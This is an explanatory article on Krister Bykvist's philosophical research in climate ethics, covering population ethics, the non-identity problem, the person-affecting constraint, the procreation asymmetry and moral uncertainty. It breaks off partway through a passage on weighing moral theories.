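# Krister Bykvist on climate ethics and future generations at the Institute for Futures Studies

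## What was the research programme, and what was Bykvist's part in it?

Krister Bykvist is professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University and a research leader at the Institute for Futures Studies, an independent research foundation in Stockholm funded by the government and outside grants. Before that, Bykvist taught philosophy at Oxford from 2001 to 2013. In the profile *Krister Bykvist*, Bykvist describes uncertainty and change in values and norms as the common theme of most of this research. Its topics include responsibility to future generations, the nature of value and wellbeing (how good or bad a life is for the person who lives it), and the methods of ethics.

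From 2018 to 2024, Bykvist was a co-principal investigator of Climate Ethics and Future Generations, a research programme at the institute. Its members asked what people now living should do about climate change, given that their choices also determine how many people will exist later, and who they will be. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, the institute's director, was the principal investigator, and the political scientist Göran Duus-Otterström was the other co-principal investigator. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish foundation for the humanities and social sciences, funded the programme with a grant of 40,930,000 kronor.

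The programme was large by the standards of philosophy. Its final report, which the foundation publishes under Arrhenius (2017), *Climate ethics and future generations*, lists a core team of 33 researchers, about half of them based in Stockholm, along with 32 workshops, 231 articles and 70 book chapters. However, the three leaders acknowledged in the Institute for Futures Studies' *2021 Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program* (2021) that members had begun some of the listed papers before the programme started. The claim that the institute had become the world's leading hub for climate ethics also comes from the leaders themselves.

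The programme had three themes, and Bykvist worked on all of them. Members working on population ethics asked how to evaluate futures that differ in how many people exist, who they are and how well they live. The climate justice theme covered how to share costs within and between generations, whether emissions wrong future people, and what place those people have in democratic decisions. The third theme, "from theory to practice", combined the philosophical question of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right with empirical questions about demography and public attitudes.

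### Why climate policy raises unusual moral questions

Theories of justice usually concern how to divide benefits and burdens among a given group of people, but climate policy affects who is in that group. The programme's founding description, *Climate ethics and future generations*, illustrates this with a fuel tax.

Suppose a government must choose between a low fuel tax and a high one. Under the low tax, people travel more, and some have children with partners they would otherwise never have met. Those children would not exist under the high tax, which would lead to other couples and other children. In either case the children grow up, travel and have children of their own, so the difference spreads. After enough generations, the two possible populations may have hardly anyone in common.

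The low tax might also leave behind a hotter world, in which someone born a century from now has a life that is harder because of the heat but still well worth living. The ordinary test of whether the low tax harmed her compares how she fares with how she would have fared under the other policy. But under the other policy she would never have existed. Saying that the low tax made her worse off therefore seems to imply that it would have been better for her never to have existed, which is hard to believe of a life worth living. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made the puzzle famous, called it the non-identity problem. A non-identity case is a choice in which some people exist in one possible outcome but not in another.

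The puzzle does not apply to everyone. A child who is already ten when the tax passes will exist either way, and a hotter world can make that child worse off. But a familiar reason for cutting emissions, that we must not make future people worse off, does not apply to the distant people it seemed meant to protect. This does not show that the low tax is harmless or permissible, but anyone who still thinks it wrong needs another reason or another account of harm. Bykvist has worked on the second option. He and the philosopher Tim Campbell argue that a person can be harmed without being made worse off.

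Besides affecting who exists, the two taxes would very likely lead to different numbers of people, which raises a second difficulty. Comparing the outcomes then requires a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse when the number, identity and wellbeing of people vary. The simplest is the total view, on which the outcome with the larger sum of wellbeing is better.

To take an invented example, suppose the high tax leads to 8 billion people at level 60 and the low tax to 10 billion at level 50, where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. The sums are 480 billion and 500 billion, so on the total view the low tax has the better outcome. Everyone in that outcome has a worse life than anyone in the other, but the extra two billion people make up for the loss.

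By the same arithmetic, the total view implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. If everyone in a population lives at level 1, with a life barely worth living, their total exceeds that of the 8 billion people at level 60 once there are more than 480 billion of them. In general, if *n* people live at some high level *h*, a population at any positive level *e*, however low, has the greater total once its size exceeds *nh*/*e*. Many philosophers take the Repugnant Conclusion as reason enough to look for another theory.

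An alternative is to rank outcomes by average wellbeing, which favours the high tax in the example. But this also has a troubling consequence: if everyone alive is in torment at level −100, adding more people in torment at level −90 raises the average and so counts as an improvement. The problem is a general one, since impossibility theorems show that no population axiology can meet every condition on a list of plausible conditions.

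The rival theories matter to a finance ministry mainly because they can disagree about actual policies. *Climate ethics and future generations* records that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, acknowledged in 2014 that no consensus had emerged on the value of population. The panel regarded this as a serious difficulty for evaluating climate policy that most of the literature had ignored.

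A government weighing the two taxes does not know how much warming or how many births each would lead to. This is empirical uncertainty, or not knowing what will happen if one acts, and more climate science would reduce it. More climate science would not reduce evaluative uncertainty, which is not knowing how good or bad an outcome would be even if all the facts about it were known. For example, a government with a complete and accurate description of both futures could still be unsure whether two billion additional lives make up for a lower quality of life for everyone.

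Bykvist had published on this distinction five years before the programme began. In the chapter *Evaluative uncertainty, environmental ethics, and consequentialism*, Bykvist (2013) observed that philosophers had a popular answer to empirical uncertainty: choose the option with the highest expected value (the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability). They had paid far less attention to people who are confident that animal lives matter but unsure how much they matter compared with human lives, or who take the risk of human extinction seriously without knowing how bad extinction would be. The programme gave Bykvist a place to develop this line of thought.

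### Bykvist's papers in the programme

In the 2021 self-evaluation, the leaders listed the work relevant to each question in their original plan. The table shows Bykvist's share of that work, with the questions shortened. "Forthcoming" means forthcoming as of June 2021.

| Question | Bykvist's work | Date |
|---|---|---|
| What is the methodological status of the principles that generate the paradoxes of population ethics? | "Impossibility theorems – an all or nothing affair?" | Forthcoming |
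| Do the paradoxes become easier if we ask what people ought to do? | "Frick's defence of procreative asymmetry", with Campbell | Forthcoming |
| Do emissions wrong future people even if they do not harm them? | "Persson's Merely Possible Persons", with Campbell | 2020 |
| How should we act when unsure which moral theories to apply? | *Moral Uncertainty*, with William MacAskill and Toby Ord | 2020 |
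| The same question, for changes in population | "Evaluative uncertainty and population ethics" | Forthcoming |
| What are people's intuitions in climate ethics, and how can attitudes change? | "Governing for Future Generations", with Malcolm Fairbrother, Arrhenius and Campbell | 2021 |
| How can we compare values across theories? (added after the programme began) | "Taking values seriously" and "Evaluative Uncertainty and Value Magnitudes" | 2021; no date given |

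These pairings leave out "Person-affecting and non-identity", a paper that matters for the non-identity problem. The leaders listed it twice among their publications, under 2019 and 2020, without tying it to a question. It concerns the principle that the fuel-tax case challenges, the person-affecting constraint, which holds that one outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone.

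The pairings are also looser than they look in a table. The question about emissions is whether they wrong future people, given that they may not harm them. Bykvist and Campbell address this question indirectly in their reply to the philosopher Ingmar Persson, where they defend a sense of harm and benefit that needs no comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. If they are right, the assumption that emissions may not harm future people is less secure than it seemed in the plan. Their other joint paper concerns the procreation asymmetry, the view that the misery in a possible person's life counts morally against creating her, while happiness in it would not count in favour. They argue that the philosopher Johann Frick, who had developed one of the most detailed duty-based accounts of the asymmetry, fails to explain it.

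Bykvist returned to the impossibility theorems in the programme's last collection of preprints, *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 6* (Mosquera and Torpman 2024). In "Escaping the Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics", he treats the theorems' conditions as ones a theory can satisfy to varying degrees.

Apart from the attitude survey, these papers are among the programme's more theoretical work, and colleagues did much of the work closer to policy. Duus-Otterström examined whether to count emissions against the country that consumes a product instead of the one that makes it, and argued that this would be fairer but possibly less effective, because more emissions would fall outside states' direct regulatory reach. Campbell, Martin Kolk and Julia Mosquera used standard demography to argue that if everyone had children above the replacement rate, later generations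 would soon be unable to do the same, which is a problem for anyone who believes in a universal right to reproduce at that rate. Some work combined theory and policy. Arrhenius found that a well-known principle of democracy, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, can lead to the Repugnant Conclusion when applied across generations.

### Bykvist's current projects

By 2021 the leaders had noticed that their application contained nothing on how people should coordinate their efforts against climate change. According to the self-evaluation, Bykvist and others were planning to take this up. The resulting project, Ethics of Coordination, runs from 2023 to 2026 with Bykvist as principal investigator, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Ethics of coordination*. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond is again the funder, this time providing 10,902,000 kronor.

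The project is about what Bykvist, in the grant summary *Ethics of coordination*, calls a collective harm problem, in which many people together do serious harm although each person's contribution is minuscule. One driver's fuel makes no noticeable difference to the climate, but the fuel of all drivers together makes a large one. The project's members ask what could justify duties to coordinate, what an individual must do alone about climate change, and what individuals and states must do to coordinate their actions with those of others.

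The first collection of preprints, *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change Vol. 1* (Campbell and Torpman 2024), has nine papers, including one by Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen on "moral Hi-Lo cases", a type of example that the philosopher Donald Regan introduced. In a simple version, two people must each choose A or B. The outcome is worth 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. If both choose B, each has done the best they could given the other's choice, since switching alone would reduce the value from 6 to 0. Neither has therefore acted wrongly under a moral theory that requires each person to produce the best available outcome, although the pair has plainly gone wrong by missing the outcome worth 10.

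Bykvist and Klint Jensen (2024), in *Having It Both Ways?*, argue that some climate cases really have this structure, and that it is a problem for other moral theories besides utilitarianism. A common remedy is to require each agent to take a cooperative stance. They object that this risks describing a different situation from the one that caused the problem. In that different situation, the remedy depends on an agent's actual influence on others, since merely possible influence is not enough. Even then, they argue, the stance may not be mandatory once it carries realistic burdens.

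Other papers in the collection stay closer to the old programme. Campbell and Patrick Kaczmarek challenge the argument that having a child is often wrong because of the carbon dioxide the child will emit. They trace the argument to a principle about avoiding harm, which they reject because it has implausible implications.

The Swedish Research Council funds Bykvist's second project, Transformative Ethics, which began in 2025 and runs to 2029. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Transformative ethics* introduces the project with the example of a person deaf from birth who could receive a cochlear implant. The implant would bring experiences that the person cannot now imagine. It might also change what the person cares about, making it unclear whether their preferences before or after the operation should count. This problem is related to evaluative uncertainty but is more severe in one respect.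 Someone unsure how bad extinction would be has at least a rough idea of what extinction is, whereas the deaf person may be unable to grasp the outcome at all.

Bykvist has also worked on this problem before. The philosopher L. A. Paul had argued that choices of this sort, such as whether to become a parent, cannot be rational on the usual picture of rational decision-making. Bykvist and H. Orri Stefánsson, who is now a member of the project, examined that argument in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017). Bykvist returned to Paul's work in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences* (2019).

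In *A plea for modelling in ethics*, a 2025 paper on method, Bykvist and Roussos argue that moral philosophers already build models, much as scientists do, without recognising them as models. They think philosophers should do more modelling, and would do it better if they took some lessons from the philosophy of science.

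## Can people be harmed or benefited by being brought into existence?

Hardly anyone denies that creating a person whose life is nothing but misery makes the world worse, other things being equal. It is harder to say for whom it is worse. If it is worse for the miserable person, it seems that she would have been better off never existing, and it is unclear what that could mean. In "Person-affecting and non-identity", published in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 2* (Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen 2020), Bykvist uses this difficulty to argue against the person-affecting constraint.

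### The argument against the person-affecting constraint

Take two invented climate policies, Strict and Lax. People now alive fare equally well under both. Under Strict, 8 billion people live in the next century at wellbeing 60. Under Lax, 8 billion entirely different people live then at wellbeing 40. Ines is one of the people who exist only under Strict, and Omar is one of those who exist only under Lax. Strict seems to have the better outcome, but three principles together imply that it does not:

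1. *The person-affecting constraint.* If one outcome is better than another, it is better for someone who exists in at least one of them.
2. *"Better for" entails "better off".* If an outcome is better for a person, she is better off in it.
3. *Wellbeing entails being.* No one can be better off, or worse off, existing than not existing.

Ines does not exist under Lax, so by the third principle she is not better off under Strict, and by the second, Strict is not better for her. Omar does not exist under Strict, so Lax is not worse for him. Since people now alive fare the same either way, Strict is better for nobody, and by the first principle it is not better than Lax. The same reasoning with "worse" in place of "better" shows that Strict is not worse than Lax either.

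This result doesn't depend on the particular welfare levels. If the people under Lax lived at −60, in lives of unrelieved suffering, the principles would still imply that Strict is not better. Someone attached to the constraint might accept that for 60 and 40, but would be unlikely to accept it for 60 and −60. In *The Value of Existence*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) use a case like the second, called "Future Bliss or Hell", and take it as clear that bliss is better. They therefore agree with Bykvist that one of the principles is false, but they reject the second principle, while Bykvist rejects the constraint.

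Bykvist words the constraint so that it does not fail for irrelevant reasons. He sets aside the value of equality, because an egalitarian might think that making the best-off worse off is an improvement even though it is better for nobody. "Someone" must also include people who exist in only one of the outcomes. If it covered only actual people, a blissful future could not be better than a hellish one when both contained only people who will never in fact exist.

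### Can someone who never exists be worse off?

One way to save the constraint is to deny the third principle. In *On the social and personal value of existence*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015) point out that we can talk sensibly about the further children Nelson would have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar. We can describe such a child in detail and ask which outcome is better for him. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a person who never exists has no level of wellbeing, but they suggest that some level of wellbeing counts as equivalent to never existing. On their view, any life above that level is better for the person than never existing, and never existing would be worse for him even if he never existed.

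Bykvist argues that if "equivalent" here means "equally good for the person", never existing must have the same level of wellbeing as the life it is equivalent to, just as anyone exactly as tall as a person of 170 cm is also 170 cm tall. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that never existing has no level of wellbeing. Bykvist adds that for you to be better off in one outcome than in another, each must have a value for you if it came about, and the first value must be higher. There is no such value for Ines under Lax.

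Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve could reply that the observer they have in mind, who ranks outcomes on a person's behalf, might place Ines's absence below her life at 60 without giving her absence any value. But "better off" would then mean less than it does when we compare two lives that the same person could lead, and that ordinary meaning made the constraint attractive.

The philosopher Melinda Roberts assigns non-existence a wellbeing level of zero. She argues that a person who never exists has no properties, and that having no properties amounts to zero wellbeing. She compares this to having zero money in China, which is possible for someone who does not live there. Bykvist replies that having zero money in China just means having no money there. In that sense Ines has no wellbeing under Lax, but neither do Bykvist's socks or the number 2, and nobody would say their wellbeing is neutral. A person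 whose wellbeing is neutral is worse off than her happy neighbours, and we may feel sorry for her if she could have had a good life. Neither is true of someone who has no wellbeing at all.

Bykvist also explains why Roberts's view is tempting. There is more wellbeing for Ines under Strict than under Lax, just as there is more water in the ocean than in a dry desert, because there is some in one and none in the other. It does not follow that Ines is better off under Strict.

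### Merely possible people

A more radical proposal is that there are no non-identity cases. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that everything exists necessarily. If your parents had never conceived you, you would still have existed, but as a merely possible person, which is something that is not a person but could have been one. On this view, Ines would exist under Lax too, so the comparison could include her.

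Bykvist grants for the sake of argument that there are merely possible people, and asks whether a merely possible person could have wellbeing. It would have no mind, no body, no place in space and no causal powers. It could have had a mind, but that does not give it the capacity for one, just as you do not have the capacity to jump to the moon even though there is a possible world in which you do. Bykvist also considers what would follow if his parents had decided against a second child and he would have had a great life. The view that merely possible people have wellbeing implies that his parents would have made him much worse off. Others would then have reason to feel sympathy for him as an unborn possibility, which he finds absurd.

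Ingmar Persson has argued that not existing is worse for merely possible beings than existing with a good life. Bykvist and Campbell, in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, reconstruct the argument as follows. For a merely possible being, non-existence is neither good nor bad overall. Whatever is neither good nor bad overall for a being is worse for it than something good. So non-existence is worse for it than a good life. Persson called the premises of the original argument "incontestable".

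Their main objection to the reconstruction, which Bykvist also makes to Roberts, is that being neither good nor bad for someone is not the same as being neutral. A number, for example, has neither a positive nor a negative temperature, but it is not at zero degrees, because it has no temperature.

They also raise a dilemma about Tommy, a child whose painful condition made his whole life miserable. Persson wants to say that things would have been better for Tommy had he not existed, because they would have been neutral for some merely possible being. If that being is Tommy, something with no location or causal powers could have been a flesh-and-blood child, which they think impossible. If it is not Tommy, nothing true of it makes things better for him. The dilemma depends on the claim that concrete things are essentially concrete, which Williamson denies. The case against Williamson's version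 therefore rests mostly on Bykvist's argument that merely possible people have no wellbeing.

Persson had compared merely possible beings to an infant born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness, whose existence is neither good nor bad for it but seems worse for it than a conscious, happy life would be. Bykvist and Campbell answer that the infant is at least a living animal. They also doubt that the infant would benefit from acquiring a working brain, since on some theories of personal identity a new individual would then come into existence. In *Reply to Bykvist and Campbell on Possible Beings*, Persson (2021) denies that any theory of our identity is correct. That denial bears on their doubt about the infant, but it does not affect the distinction between neutral value and no value.

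### Better for her, but not better off

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that Ines would not be worse off under Lax, but they think Strict is better for her. "Better for" relates two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract, so they exist whether or not they obtain. If Strict comes about, Ines exists too, so all three exist and the relation can hold. Her life can then be better for her than her non-existence, although her non-existence would not have been worse for her had it come about, because she would not have existed to stand in the relation. This view keeps the constraint and still allows Strict to be better than Lax.

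Bykvist had earlier relied on a principle that he called Accessibility: a state that is better or worse for someone than another would remain so if it obtained. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz replied in 2015 that this does not follow from the logic of relations, and proposed that it holds only when the person exists in both states. Bykvist now concedes the point about logic. His paper in the Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen volume offers a different argument, which their earlier reply does not address:

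1. If A is better for a person than B, then the value of A for her is greater than the value of B for her.
2. If a state of affairs has a certain value for her, then something could have that value for her by realising it.
3. Something can have value for her by realising a state of affairs only if that state obtains and she exists.

Suppose Ines's existence is better for her than her non-existence. By the first premise, her non-existence has some value for her, even if only neutral. By the other two, it must be possible for her not to exist while she exists. That is a contradiction, so her existence is not better for her than her non-existence.

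Bykvist arrives at the second, unfamiliar premise by generalising from properties. If courage is good, people can be good by being courageous, and if sharpness is good in a knife, a knife can be good by being sharp. He regards states of affairs as similar to properties, since they are ways things could be. A state that is good for you must therefore be able to make something good for you.

The generalisation is natural, but an opponent could treat Ines's non-existence as an exception. Courage and sharpness are things that something can have, whereas her non-existence removes the person whose good is at issue. The first premise is also open to doubt if "better for" does not compare two amounts of value. *Better to be than not to be?* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2012) describes an account on which it need not. The account relies on the fitting-attitudes analysis, on which value is understood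 in terms of the attitudes we ought to have.

They illustrate it with a guardian angel who acts only for the sake of her charge. She would bring him into existence if his life would be good, but not if it would be bad. So we ought to prefer, for his sake, that he have the good life rather than not exist. And if we ought to prefer one state to another for someone's sake, they say, it is better for him.

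Bykvist thinks the argument relies on an ambiguity in "for his sake". If it means "out of respect for him", the last step fails, because we might respect a man and so prefer that he carry out his decision to die for others, even though this is not better for him. If it means "out of concern for what is better for him", the argument assumes its conclusion. If it means that we care about there being more wellbeing in his life, we should prefer that he exist, but this does not show that existing is better *for him*.

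Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could insist that the phrase has a basic meaning that we cannot define further. Bykvist then offers counterexamples. In one, a demon will kill you unless you eat disgusting mud. We ought to prefer, for your sake, that you eat it, but eating mud is not in itself better for you. This is a known problem for fitting-attitudes analyses generally, and Rabinowicz co-wrote one of the papers that shaped the debate about it. A solution to the general problem might therefore also deal with the mud example, but it would leave the charge of ambiguity unanswered.

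Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also object to this view. On this view, while we can still create a person who would suffer terribly, the angel's preference implies that never existing is better for him. Once we have irrevocably decided not to create him, it is no longer better for him, because he will never exist. They find this shift very implausible. They avoid it by holding that never existing remains better for him, while Bykvist avoids it by denying that it was ever better for him.

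### A weaker principle

Bykvist does not conclude that outcomes can be better for reasons that have nothing to do with people's lives. He replaces the constraint with an extended person-affecting principle, on which A is better than B only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- someone who exists in both is better off in A than in B;
- A is good for someone who exists in A but not in B;
- B is bad for someone who exists in B but not in A.

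A life at 60 is good for Ines, so Strict meets the second condition and can be better than Lax. But a life at 40 is good for Omar, so Lax also meets the condition, and the principle equally allows Lax to be better than Strict. The principle gives only a necessary condition for being better. To conclude that Strict is better, we need a further principle, for example that of two populations of the same size, the one in which everyone has a better life is better.

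When the lives under Lax are at −60, the principle does imply that Lax cannot be better than Strict. Lax is then good for nobody who exists only under Lax, Strict is bad for nobody who exists only under Strict, and those who exist under both fare the same. But the principle still does not imply that Strict is better.

Bykvist's principle also has a drawback for anyone who hoped to use the constraint against the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that the original constraint, combined with the view that existence is never better for anyone, might block this conclusion, since a huge population of people with lives barely worth living would be better for none of them. Bykvist's principle does not block it in this way, because a life at level 1 is still good for the person who lives it, so the huge population meets the second condition.

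Arrhenius and Rabinowicz can also accept the extended principle. They would add that when outcome A is good for someone who exists only in A, it is also better for her than outcome B. Bykvist doubts that this addition justifies giving up plausible principles about value, since both sides already agree that an outcome can be better without making anyone better off.

### Harm without being worse off

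In *The benefits of coming into existence*, Bykvist (2007) had already argued that we can harm or benefit people by creating them, even if existing is neither better nor worse for anyone. We can do so in the sense that we can create things that are bad or good for them. Tommy's parents gave him a life that was bad for him, although they did not make him worse off than he would otherwise have been. This is a non-comparative harm. Giving someone a life that is good for them is likewise a non-comparative benefit.

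Persson objects that such benefits cannot give us reasons to create anyone. Suppose you can either create Ada, who would have a good life, or help Ben, who exists anyway. If you help Ben, Ada never exists, so nobody has missed out and the supposed reason to create her disappears. Bykvist and Campbell reply that this assumes that only people who will actually exist can give us reasons. They think it is enough that Ada would have a good life if you created her, which is true whatever you do.

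Persson also points out that giving someone a benefit may prevent her from getting a larger one, and then you have no reason, as far as she is concerned, to give her the smaller one. They agree that you have no reason to give her the smaller benefit *rather than* the larger. But you may still have a reason to give it rather than nothing, and when you create someone, the alternative is nothing.

The idea applies less directly to climate change than to Tommy. Omar's life at 40 is good for him, so Lax does not harm him by giving him that life. We could say that Lax harms him through particular bad conditions in it, such as an illness caused by heat. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has defended a similar view, that creating someone can harm her if her life contains certain bad features. But then we must explain why these harms matter so much when Omar's whole life is good and he could not have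 had a better one. Alternatively, we could appeal to benefits, since Strict gives 8 billion people better lives than Lax gives 8 billion others. But that explanation implies that we have a reason to create happy people, which the procreation asymmetry denies.

### Frick's defence of the asymmetry

The asymmetry is hard to reconcile with a preference for Strict. If the choice between creating someone at wellbeing level 60 and creating nobody is morally indifferent, and the same is true at level 40, it seems to follow that the choice between 60 and 40 is indifferent too. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) attempts to explain the asymmetry without this result. Frick argues that philosophers have mistakenly treated wellbeing as something to promote, when our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existence.

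Frick compares creating people to making promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, and if you know you could not keep it, you have a reason not to make it. But you have no reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept. Likewise, if you create a person, you have a reason to give her a good life, and if you could not, you have a reason not to create her. But you have no reason to create happy people just so that there will be more of them.

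Bykvist and Campbell first replied in a paper published in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 4* (Roussos and Bowman 2021). They begin with Frick's claim that a reason to give a person wellbeing is grounded in that person and so depends on her existence. If this holds for happiness, it ought to hold for misery. But our reason not to create a miserable child cannot depend on the child's existence, because then acting on the reason would remove it. Frick accepts this, and so allows that some reasons grounded in a person do not depend on her existence. Bykvist and Campbell argue that unless Frick can explain why the reason to create a happy person could not also be of this kind, he has restated the asymmetry instead of explaining it. The comparison with promises cannot provide that explanation, since Frick concedes that it would beg the question without an independent argument.

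Frick also argues, more formally, that I have a reason to make it true that *if I create a new person, her life is worth living*. When I have a reason to make "if *p*, then *q*" true and *q* is unavoidably false, I have a reason to avoid *p*. So if any child I had would be miserable, I have a reason not to have one, which is the first half of the asymmetry.

For the second half, Frick observes that the conditional does not imply a reason to create a happy child. Bykvist and Campbell accept this but point out that Frick needs the stronger claim that there is no such reason, and the conditional leaves open whether one comes from elsewhere. This is the clearest of their objections, and it does not depend on any disputed view about existence or value.

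The choice between Strict and Lax raises another problem. Frick holds that if we create someone, we have reason to want her life to be as good as it could conceivably be, not just as good as we can make it. This favours creating Ines at 60 over Omar at 40, because 60 is closer to the ideal. But if the best possible life is at 100, creating Ines at 60 gives us something to regret for her sake, while creating nobody does not, so we seem to have a reason not to create her. Frick could appeal instead to what we would have reason to welcome, since we would welcome Ines's life more than Omar's. But we would also have reason to welcome Ines's life if the alternative were nobody, and it is then hard to deny that this is a reason to create her.

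In the published version, *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) now call Frick's account more plausible than its predecessors, but still find that it explains the asymmetry only by relying on another, unexplained asymmetry. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separately objects that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern persons with reasons that concern states of affairs.

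These objections do not show that the asymmetry is false. Someone could accept it as basic, with no deeper explanation, but it would then be harder to defend against those who think that happy lives count in favour of creating people just as miserable ones count against it. The philosopher Nils Holtug has discussed a compromise on which we have a reason to create happy people, but a weaker one than our reason not to create miserable people.

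Campbell and Patrick Kaczmarek have since extended the criticism to other defences. *The parent trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2025) considers theories on which an act's wrongness can depend on whether the agent performs it. It shows that, on the existing theories of this kind, adding impermissible options to a choice can create a duty to have happy children, even when this lowers the parent's own wellbeing. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2026) examines theories on which, in certain contexts, only acts that result in harm are wrong. A known difficulty is that such theories can require us to avoid creating a person with a good life merely because that life could have been better.

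## What should we do when we are unsure what future lives or nature are worth?

In the 2013 chapter, Bykvist asks how uncertainty about what animals are worth or how bad human extinction would be should affect consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. He thinks consequentialists can keep their theory as it is, although some philosophers had argued that they must radically revise it to deal with such uncertainty.

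MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) illustrate the disagreement in *Moral Uncertainty* with a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would either keep Anne alive at half her healthy level of welfare or cure Charlotte completely. If Susan splits the drug, both survive at slightly less than half their healthy levels. She is certain that welfare should be summed across individuals, but thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

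| Susan's option | Value if Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing | Value if it counts equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Anne all of it | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split it | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Give Charlotte all of it | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan knows that splitting the drug is not the best option on either hypothesis. It still looks like the sensible choice, because it is nearly the best on both, while each of the other options might be a grave mistake.

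### Is the sensible act also the right one?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman thinks it is. On Zimmerman's proposal, the right act is the one with the greatest "expectable" value, which takes account of uncertainty about values as well as facts. If an act could lead to several outcomes, and there are several hypotheses about what those outcomes are worth, its expectable value is

Σᵢ Σⱼ *pᵢ* × *qⱼ* × *vᵢⱼ*

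where *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *i*, *qⱼ* is the probability that valuation *j* is correct, and *vᵢⱼ* is the value of outcome *i* on that valuation. Ordinary expected value leaves out *qⱼ*, as if we knew the correct valuation. Susan knows what each option will do, so only the *qⱼ* matter, and the last column of the table gives the expectable values. Splitting the drug comes out as right.

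Bykvist objects to Zimmerman that whether an act is right depends on how things actually go, not on the agent's evidence. If Charlotte's welfare does count equally, giving her the whole vial would do the most good, even though Susan's evidence is evenly balanced. Consequentialists should therefore accept that people who are unsure about values risk acting wrongly. Splitting the drug is still the rational choice given Susan's beliefs.

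This has the odd result that Susan knowingly does something wrong and we think well of her for it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that she has a valid excuse, because she tries to find out what is right but cannot, and accepts a minor wrong to avoid risking a major one.

The objection is more persuasive to some consequentialists than to others. Hiller and Kahn's *Introduction* to the volume that contains Bykvist's chapter distinguishes consequentialists who judge acts by their actual results from those who judge them by the results the agent could expect. The second group already believes that evidence about the climate can help to make a climate policy right. Bykvist's objection gives them no reason to treat evidence about values differently that does not also count against their own view. Those who judge by actual results have a different problem, which is that ordinary people rarely if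 ever know what the theory requires of them. Bykvist (2020) calls this the "ignorance challenge" in *Consequentialism, ignorance, and uncertainty*.

In *Consequentialism and Environmental Ethics*, a review of the volume, Peterson (2014) looks for a position between the two. Perhaps rightness comes in degrees, so that an act is right to a high degree if it is very probably the best. To avoid making evidence a source of rightness, Peterson suggests there may be a special kind of moral probability that is neither a degree of belief nor a measure of evidence. But it is hard to see what this would be. If animals matter as much as humans, that is presumably a necessary truth, and a necessary truth has no objective chance between 0 and 1.

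Bykvist has since become less insistent on his original position. In the essay *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, he describes three options: to separate morality from rationality, to recognise a second, "subjective" moral ought that depends on one's beliefs, or to follow Zimmerman. He declines to choose because all three give the same practical advice. *Moral Uncertainty* is also neutral. It calls an option "appropriate" if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would not prefer any alternative.

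The philosopher Brian Weatherson doubts that there is any such further question because, in his view, we should simply do what is right, whether or not we know what that is. MacAskill and colleagues respond by extending Susan's case. She could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought hard about animals and explains her conclusions. On either hypothesis, buying the letter and then treating the right patient is slightly worse than just treating the right patient. Yet buying the letter seems plainly sensible, and a theory based only on what is in fact right cannot explain why.

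### Weighing moral views against each other

If you simply act on the moral theory you find most probable, you ignore how much is at stake. Suppose you have 51% confidence in a theory on which an act is slightly better than the alternative, and 49% in one on which it is gravely wrong. Under this rule, you would have to go ahead. What you should do under the rule also depends on how we count theories. Someone with 2% confidence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, would have to act as a utilitarian, even if the act were wrong on all 98 versions.

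MacAskill and colleagues instead propose treating moral uncertainty like empirical uncertainty. We multiply an option's "choiceworthiness" on each moral theory (the strength of the reasons to choose it) by our credence in that theory (how confident we are that it is true), then add up the results. The appropriate option is the one with the highest total.

One of their arguments concerns Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it is wrong to eat a person, and unsure whether chickens are persons in the morally relevant sense. But she cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If we should treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, it could be extremely important for her to find out which kind hers is before she decides, which seems bizarre.

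The proposal can recommend acting on a view that the agent thinks is probably false. Suppose researchers could cure a minor illness in a few people by doing very painful tests on many animals. Bykvist argues in the essay that even someone who thinks it much more likely that humans matter more should oppose the tests, if she gives some credence to the view that animals matter equally and enough animals would suffer. The tests would do enormous harm if that view is true, while forgoing them would lose only a slight human benefit if it is false.

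Expected choiceworthiness requires a lot of information. Each theory must tell us how much better one option is than another, and we must be able to compare these differences across theories. MacAskill and colleagues propose other methods where this information is missing:

- Some theories only rank the options. For these they recommend the Borda Rule, a voting method in which an option scores points for each option it beats and loses points for each that beats it. We then weight the scores by our credence in each theory.
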